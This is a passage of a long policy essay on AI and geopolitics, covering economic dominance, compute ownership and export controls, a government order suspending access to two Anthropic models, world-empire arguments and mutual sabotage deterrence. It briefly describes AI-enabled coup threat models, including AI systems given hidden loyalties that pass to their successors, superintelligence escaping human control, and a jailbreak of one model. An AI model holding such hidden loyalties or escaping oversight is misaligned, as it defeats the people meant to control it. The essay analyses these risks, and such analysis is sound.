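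A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover a great deal before it could make more of those chips. Davidson accepts that breaking off trade would be expensive. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have its majority of world output, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to get terms that kept it ahead.

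Members of a winning bloc might still hesitate to leave others behind, because the same could later happen to them. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doesn't think this risk would necessarily stop them. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

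### How long the others stay behind

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of a technology to people who didn't invent it. Copying is faster than inventing. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing spent on an answer. Davidson says this alone made similar systems much easier to build. People can also learn from products they are able to buy, by distilling a model (training another model on its outputs) or taking a robot apart.

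Open-weight models give some idea of how long copying takes. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so others can download the models and run them on their own machines. The research group Epoch AI compares these models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025. For models released from January to May 2026, Epoch AI puts the lag at four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, the best open model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

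These lags would put the rest of the world near the left-hand column of the table, where a leader gains little unless growth is extraordinarily fast. But the comparison covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may keep its best model to itself. The lag would grow if the leader cut off the access that imitators rely on. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. Even with that lag, the leader would have less than 32% of world output at 30% growth.

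A country can also have an advanced model without an economy that makes wide use of it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity or computing, change the balance of power mostly by spreading through the economy, which takes decades. The country that gains most is the one that trains enough ordinary engineers to apply them, which may not be the country that made the breakthroughs. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the science behind the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and mechanical skills spread widely through its industries. In the 1980s, Japan looked set to overtake the United States through its success in electronics, but it never did.

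If Ding is right, a lead in frontier models is a poor predictor of who will dominate. The leader's factories and hospitals might take so long to adopt AI that its 30% growth came late or never, while a country with weaker models but better technical colleges pulled ahead. His argument is less reassuring for poor countries, which can download an open model four months after the leader has an equivalent one and then wait ten years for enough engineers and electricity to use it widely. Their real delay would be closer to the one in the right-hand column.

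Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, and in all of them people had to learn the new skills. An AI system that can do an engineer's job might install itself in factories, and so spread much faster than electric motors did. Faster adoption would help latecomers as well as the leader, if the latecomers could get the system.

Physical limits slow every country down, but not equally. Advanced AI still needs workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson expects American AI systems to instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots, so the robots would be in Germany. Chips are more concentrated, with most of them on one side. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the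 figure could be around 1% by 2028. The leader may also run short of chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they use a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will have to follow the pace of chip production more closely.

A leading country that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore have to stop its technology from spreading, and the United States would have to stop its companies from selling it. Those companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese ones. Davidson can imagine two situations in which a government would do this anyway. A small group might seize power at home and use obedient AI systems to run the country. Or the United States and its allies might agree to keep advanced AI from authoritarian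 states, extending the export controls that already cover AI chips. He considers the second more likely, and it would leave a bloc of several governments in charge.

A temporary economic lead could still become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. If a country had 90% of world output for a few decades and used it to claim 90% of the solar system's resources, other countries could later copy all its technology but have nothing left to claim. Davidson deliberately leaves out military questions, including whether rivals would allow this.

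### Withdrawing the service

A supplier can put pressure on a customer that can't quickly replace its product, even with less than 90% of world output. On 12 June 2026, the American government sent Anthropic an order about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the export-control directive required it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

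The letter cited national security but gave no details or evidence. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. The company said the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It supported a legal power to block unsafe models but said this order had not followed a transparent and fair process, and it called the affair a misunderstanding. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but neither side disputes what the order covered, which matters more here.

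The order shows that a government can cut foreigners off from a frontier model in an evening, with no warning to customers, but not that it can use this power to rule them. Washington was not asking any foreign government for anything, and an order aimed at all foreigners gives none of them a reason to behave better than the others. The order was also clumsy, since it took the models away from Americans too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check their users' nationality. Such checks would let a government threaten to cut off one country's citizens without affecting its neighbours.

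How much a threat like this hurts depends on which part of the AI stack the supplier controls.

| What the supplier withdraws | What stops | What the customer still has |
|---|---|---|
| A model offered online | Every service that relies on it, at once | Its own data, and the option of another model |
| Cloud computing | The models and data it keeps there, at once | Whatever it has copied elsewhere, if it can find chips to run it |
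| Chips | New deliveries, and perhaps software support | The chips it has already installed |
| An open-weight model | Future versions | The version it has downloaded |

When foreign customers of Anthropic lost access to Fable 5 in June, they had to go through the trouble of switching to the next best model and lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over it. If open models are four months behind, losing a closed model sets a country back about four months, provided it has the compute to run a replacement. This makes compute a stronger means of pressure than models.

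### Who owns the compute

The United States is clearly dominant in AI on most measures. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

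Ownership is concentrated too. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Unlike the 72%, this figure counts chips by the company that owns them, wherever they are, and American companies often build data centres abroad. It leaves out smuggled chips, so it somewhat understates China's holdings.

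A country can have a large data centre on its soil and little control over it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, suggest asking how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chipmakers come from. They examined nine leading cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an Oxford count of 132 cloud hubs with AI capability, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. These three totals are similar, but they don't account for the size of the hubs, who owns them or who makes their chips. A hub in Frankfurt that belongs to an American company and runs on Nvidia chips is European only by location. The American government could order the company to stop running it even if a German court ordered the company to keep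 it running.

In South America only Brazil had such a hub, and in Africa only South Africa did. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines what this uneven distribution means for states that hope to govern AI through the data centres on their territory. Most states have few such data centres or none. ITPro also quotes Vili Lehdonvirta, who worked on both papers, as saying that countries that produce computing power could gain the kind of influence oil producers have had. But oil exporters have found it hard to punish a single customer, because the customer can buy from someone else. A country that produces computing power would therefore have the most influence if it controlled nearly all of the supply.

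Even the security services of rich countries already depend on foreign cloud companies. The British intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secrets on Amazon's platform, according to an article from the Oxford Internet Institute. One option the article describes is for Britain to rely even more on American cloud companies and manage the risk through politics. That may work for a close ally with something to offer in return, but it would be harder for a country with less to bargain with.

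Suppliers sell products meant to ease worries about relying on foreign AI. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) surveyed "AI sovereignty" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they can give a country more control over its infrastructure, its data and the models it runs locally, but often only rearrange its dependence. A ministry that moves from an American cloud to its own data centre with American chips is safer from a sudden shutdown, but still needs US permission to buy the next generation of chips.

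Almost no country can be fully independent in AI. Brookings (2026) finds choke points at every layer, from minerals and energy to models and applications, and recommends "managed interdependence". A government would map what it depends on at each layer, find more than one supplier where it can, and insist on technical standards that let it move its data and software elsewhere. The country would then have less to fear from being cut off, so the threat would be less useful against it, but only while there are other suppliers to move to.

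### Companies or governments

Companies own most of this machinery, so the foreign power in control might be a company rather than a government. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies best known for frontier models, rent nearly all of their compute, mostly from firms such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, as Epoch AI explains. A company like Amazon can therefore have power over an AI developer, the developer's customers and the governments that store files with it. Lehdonvirta argues in *Cloud Empires* that large technology companies are in some cases becoming more powerful than states.

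Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then have to build more machines and factories than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company starting with $1 trillion would have to double its capital nine times, to $512 trillion. To do this in nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after the arrival of human-level AI, which would mean nine years. He later added that he found the idea more plausible if AI had already gone through a burst of improving its own software. A company could withhold sales that would help rivals more easily than a country could, because its managers can refuse them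 directly, while a government has to restrain many competing firms.

A company would also have to do all this without its own government stepping in. In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed a government order the same day it received it, though it disagreed with the order and said the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. At least in the United States, the state can still tell the companies that hold the machines whom to serve. That could change if the state came to depend on those machines. Davidson suggests that a company trying to keep its monopoly would work to make the government too reliant on its services to act against it. A foreign supplier might gain the same hold over a weaker country.

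## What a world empire would offer and what it would cost

A country that controlled the important decisions of every other government could end the AI race, because it would have no rival left to fear. It could delay a risky system until testing was finished, apply the same safety rules to laboratories everywhere, and close any that refused to follow them.

### The case for a single authority

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that individuals without a common ruler can't rely on one another's promises, and that even peaceful ones have reason to attack first in case a neighbour is planning to. His remedy was for everyone to submit to one sovereign strong enough to punish whoever broke the peace. He noticed that kings live without such a sovereign and watch each other like gladiators, but he didn't recommend a ruler over them. He thought that kings also protected their subjects'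 work by arming against each other, so hostile kingdoms caused less misery than hostile individuals.

That answer was better in 1651, when no kingdom could destroy another overnight, though one person could kill another in his sleep. Nuclear weapons have since made states nearly as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals, and superintelligent AI might make them more vulnerable still.

A world empire would be a kind of "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). This agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and borders. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Any singleton could solve coordination problems that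 independent powers may fail to solve, such as arms races or a scramble for the resources of space. It could also prevent a single state or group from gaining a decisive advantage and using it against everybody else. Bostrom thought humanity would probably form a singleton eventually, partly because people have organised into ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation-states and regional alliances.

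In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation unless governments become far better at prevention. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials such as glass and metal. The police would then have to watch everybody in every country, because one lax country would be enough for a disaster. He imagines people wearing cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor. Bostrom doesn't claim the urn contains a black ball, and he recognises that such surveillance would be dangerous too.

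AI could become a technology of this kind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns. If many groups can build superintelligence on their own, the least cautious group may determine what happens to everyone.

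If each of 37 governments had an independent 5% chance of allowing a disaster that ruins the whole world, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95³⁷, or 85%. Under a single world authority no wiser than any of them, the chance would be 5%.

The comparison is very different for harms that stay inside one country. If ten independent states each have a one-in-ten chance of becoming a tyranny, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If a single world state has the same one-in-ten chance, that is also the chance that everyone ends up under tyranny. Real governments copy each other's mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller. Still, the case for a single authority depends on how much of the danger from AI comes from harms that any one laboratory can inflict on everyone.

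Bostrom allows that a singleton could arise from a moral code that spread everywhere, as long as others could monitor and enforce compliance well enough to make following it worthwhile. An empire is one way to get that enforcement, so the case for a singleton isn't a case for empire in particular.

### A coalition that bargains from strength

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed a narrower plan, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Its lead in AI would give it military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support, until even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete. He called this an "entente" strategy and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991",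 with democracies permanently ahead.

This would be leadership by consent for a friendly country but closer to empire for China, because if China refused, it would face a much stronger military alliance without the benefits everyone else was getting.

A country can bargain from strength only if its lead lasts long enough to use. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could also use part of its lead to make AI safe before negotiating. But a six-month lead would disappear if the leader spent six months on safety while its rival kept going. Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan also assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. They doubt that the Trump administration would use the advantage to get a safety agreement,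 since it has said it wants global AI dominance and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

Once the coalition had a decisive advantage, nobody could make it keep its promise to share the benefits. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and a rival that foresaw it would have little reason to let the coalition gain that advantage.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, mainly because nobody knows how to control such a system, so the side that built it first would lose too. The magazine *Current Affairs* criticizes the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects that Amodei is handing powerful AI to an American military that had recently invaded a sovereign country. The objection about the military is a serious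 problem for a plan that relies on the coalition's good character, though it doesn't make Chinese domination more attractive.

Amodei has changed part of the plan. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it was unclear whether humanity's political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued that democracies should avoid any use of AI that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he worried about too few "fingers on the button". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also wanted laws to protect civil liberties and great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance, with guardrails for everyone.

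By the time he appealed for a slowdown in September, he wanted the coalition to go more slowly and accept limits on its own power while keeping its lead.

### What a benevolent empire would still lack

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a world empire, which he called a universal monarchy, would be worse than separate states, even if those states sometimes fought. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so the empire would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He accepted that a world republic was the rational choice in theory, but states didn't want one, so he settled for a federation of free states that would prevent war between them.

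Kant was too pessimistic about whether a very large state could avoid despotism. India is a democracy with more people than the whole world had in 1795. AI also weakens his prediction that a world empire would collapse into anarchy. Old empires broke up partly because rulers couldn't tell what distant governors were doing. AI systems could read every official's letters, in any language, and report disloyal officials the same day. This would make it easier to keep order but would remove one of the ways past despotisms ended.

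Cruel or greedy rulers could subject people to plunder, secret police and the kind of blackmail Harari fears. A benevolent empire would avoid these harms, but its rulers could still be wrong, and they wouldn't be in charge forever.

From 1948 the Soviet government suppressed mainstream genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko. Biologists abroad kept studying genetics, and their results helped Soviet scientists discredit him in the 1960s. If the Soviet Union had ruled the world, there would have been no foreign biologists to learn from. Bostrom lists several ways outsiders limit a state's failures. A failing state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or learn from inventions made elsewhere. Its citizens can see that other societies are doing better and demand the same. A world empire would have none of these checks, however kind its rulers were.

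A world empire might require every AI laboratory to use the same test for dangerous systems, and if the test missed something, there would be no other country to develop a better one. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep different societies going inside it. That would help, as long as the central government tolerated experiments that embarrassed it.

An empire might also make its values permanent. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or more. Human rulers die and their successors gradually come to want different things, but an AI system can be copied exactly, and the copies can be checked against each other for changes. An AI system with good enough surveillance could also stop internal opposition before it became dangerous.

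A world empire could preserve the moral mistakes of sincere founders as well as the values of a tyrant. If a well-meaning world government had fixed its values in 1700, it might have kept slavery. A benevolent empire could let later generations change its rules, but the easier the rules are to change, the easier it is for someone to capture the empire by changing them. Making the rules very hard to change would prolong the founders' mistakes.

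Capture could come from inside. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can ignore orders. AI that replaces soldiers and officials could remove this protection. They describe three ways it might happen:

- A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally.
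- An insider could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which they might pass on as they helped to build their successors.
- A few people at a leading project could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

Proposed safeguards against AI-enabled coups include training AI to refuse to help with them, checking it for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. These would be useful in a world empire too, but it would be an unusually attractive target, because whoever took it over would control the whole world and have the means to keep it, without the foreign governments that someone seizing a single country would still face. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. A benevolent empire would be as exposed as any other, since its AI systems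 would be just as useful to whoever seized control of them.

The rulers might also lose control to the AI. Rendall and colleagues note that a superintelligence that escaped human control could end up at the top of the hierarchy a state had built with it. An empire could reduce this danger by ending the race and taking more time to test AI. But its founders would first have to win the race safely, or take power without superintelligence.

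Finally, some people would object even to an empire that made no mistakes. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he wished. On this view, good treatment doesn't make up for having no control over the person in charge. An elected world federation might meet this objection, but it wouldn't be an empire in the ordinary sense, because the whole population would share power.

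### Why rivals might strike first

Even people who would accept an empire once it existed could object to how it came about. Bostrom warned that it would be risky for one nation to create a singleton by force while its opponents still had significant power. Hobbes argued for a sovereign partly because people attack when they fear being attacked. The same fear would give any state that expected to be dominated a reason to attack before the empire was secure.

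Good intentions wouldn't remove that reason. Hendrycks and Khoja observe in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that American assurances about the peaceful use of superintelligence would not comfort Russia. Trying to build a benevolent empire could therefore provoke much the same war as trying to build a tyrannical one.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so neither is likely to risk an attack over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where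 many of the most advanced chips are made.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. It calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, China would fear that the attempt might succeed and leave China defenceless, or that the Americans might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. China would therefore threaten to disrupt the project, and the United States would threaten to do the same to China's.

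For the threat to work, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and disrupt it. This seems plausible at present. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An attacker could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on other targets, giving the other side several chances to back down.

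Hendrycks and colleagues also describe what states would have to do to keep the standoff stable. States should explain which steps they would take and when, and agree on what separates a destabilising project from ordinary AI. They should keep data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible, and they could allow inspections so that no state has to act on a guess.

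In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that fear of sabotage would restrain states as fear of nuclear retaliation does. The table lists some of the differences they identify between the two kinds of deterrence.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | An enemy launches missiles | AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to attack |
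| Warning | The other side can see missiles coming | States may hide projects or misjudge their strength |
| A known attacker | Usually clear | AI could imitate another state's methods |
| An effective response | Retaliation almost certainly causes devastation | Developers may rebuild or move their work |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads don't launch themselves | Advanced AI may escape control |

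Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it is finished. The prospect of sabotage may deter a developer even if the developer would never learn who was responsible. This answers the attribution objection well, but it makes the timing of an attack more important, because the attacker has to act before the project is finished.

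They propose that states treat fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, as a line they shouldn't cross. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this leaves almost no margin for error. Developers automate a little more of their research with each model, so a rival may never see a moment that justifies an attack, and the last stage could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the last stage at months to years. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly where that limit lies.

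This example also supports their critics Wildeford and Delaney, who cite the same American policy as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If an ambiguous nuclear threat protects the power grid, it might protect data centres too. MAIM works only if the United States fears Chinese sabotage more than China fears the American response.

States would also find it hard to tell whether a rival had crossed the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary espionage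 and develop better checks over time. That seems a reasonable way to start, but states would be most likely to attack by mistake in this early period, because they would know least then.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

In nuclear deterrence, the prospect of retaliation makes a first strike less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this with a formula. Let *V* be the value of winning, π the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. Striking first is worthwhile only if

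π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0.

If *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10 and π is one half, *V* must be more than 1,020. If π falls to one tenth, *V* must be more than 9,100. The paper's AI race lacks this restraint because nobody can retaliate.

MAIM tries to make a bid for superintelligence less attractive in a similar way. MIRI distinguishes two kinds of threat that MAIM might use. Deterrence by denial makes a project more likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment harms the state behind it in other ways. To compare them, the formula can be reused with *V* as the value of AI dominance, π as the chance that the project succeeds, and *I* as its cost. With invented values of 1,000 for *V* and 10 for *I*, and no punishment, a bid is worthwhile whenever π is above 1%. To deter it, sabotage alone would have to make success almost impossible. If a failed bid also brought a punishment of 1,000, π would have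 to be above 50.5% for the bid to be worthwhile. The bid would then be much easier to deter, but punishment on that scale could mean a war.

MIRI doubts that sabotage alone would be enough. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version, and cyberattacks rarely reach every machine. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. MIRI admits that the sample is small. Some leaders might also avoid a project they expected to lose, even if the possible prize was enormous.

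Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a delay is still useful. A state that wants to protect its project has to spend money and time it could have used on research. If it also refuses inspections and ignores warnings, other states learn that it is determined to dominate. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that deterrence would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently, which could still leave more time to make AI safe or reach an agreement.

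Better protection could make this slower race more dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes. A rival would then have fewer ways to give a warning before choosing between war and submission. Wildeford and Delaney nevertheless describe an alternative in which the United States protects its projects, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this plan risky but think it might be no worse than MAIM without clear agreements. This plan would keep a decisive American victory possible, and that possibility would make China consider attacking early.

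Other proposals try to avoid that choice. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to detect than a model's abilities and would leave more time to respond, but some of AI's benefits would arrive later. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends that the United States prepare to withstand an adversary's AI-enabled military advances, whatever the pace of the race. A state that could survive being behind would have less reason to attack first.

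## How the world could split into separate AI blocs

A government that expects a rival to dominate AI can build its own chips, data centres and models, which no foreign government can switch off. This is less drastic than attacking the rival. If the rival responds by withholding more technology, the government has more reason to replace whatever it still imports. After enough rounds of this, the two sides' machines and software no longer work together. Harari calls this divide the Silicon Curtain, and it can form even if neither side planned it.

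As of late 2026, the United States and China have separated most in chips and much less in models, many of which anyone can download.

### Chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It now forbids the sale of Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips and decides case by case on the H20 and the more powerful H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. China also restricts purchases, because it doesn't want to depend on the chips Washington will sell. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* describes guidelines that require data centres with government support to use only Chinese chips, even if this means replacing foreign ones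 in a half-finished project.

Chinese chips are quickly replacing American ones in China, at least by number. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Nvidia's market share fell to 34%, from 55% in 2025. But a typical Huawei chip is less powerful than a recent Nvidia one, so Huawei is still far behind in total computing power. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output of computing power at under 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, gives a figure of 4% for 2026, even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips.

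The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make it in volume. Huawei can partly compensate by linking hundreds of weaker chips into one system, but that uses more of the chips China is already short of.

Software makes the separation hard to undo. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Its Chinese equivalents are buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Chinese developers prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Some are moving to Chinese platforms anyway, including DeepSeek, which is rewriting its code for Huawei's. When the Chinese company SenseTime released a model in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers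 had it running on their hardware the same day, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026). The article also cites a Chinese research academy's warning that moving models between platforms is expensive. A company that has paid to move has little reason to pay to move back if the US government relaxes its controls, since it could tighten them again a year later.

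### Data centres and the rule of November 2026

Controls on shipping chips to China left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips abroad. A laboratory in Beijing could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Other estimates of the overall share are as high as about 30%.

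On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips, a tiny cluster by frontier standards. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several linked sites. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

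National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad. The owner of a Malaysian data centre that used to serve local banks may now need American permission to start renting the same machines to a Chinese laboratory. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

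This rule depends on the user's nationality, whereas earlier controls mostly depended on the chip's location. American law can now stop a Chinese customer from using Taiwanese-made chips in a Malaysian data centre. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman calls it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

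The rule has gaps. As written, it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a user sees. In Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, the company that runs the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer. ChinaTalk believes that customer is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An inspector would struggle to tell whether ByteDance's chips were ranking videos or training a model.

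ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, the rule will have delayed China's frontier compute by a little over a month for each tenth of the country's rented compute that it blocks. The delay would be more than five months if strict enforcement blocked half of the rented compute, and little more than two if lax enforcement blocked a fifth. Chinese models would probably be delayed less, since their developers can still learn from American models.

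Chinese companies felt the effects within weeks. Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. But those suppliers can't make enough chips. China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, was already running at 98% of capacity, and some customers were waiting over a year for the latest chips. For now, the rule leaves Chinese companies with less computing power, however much they are willing to pay.

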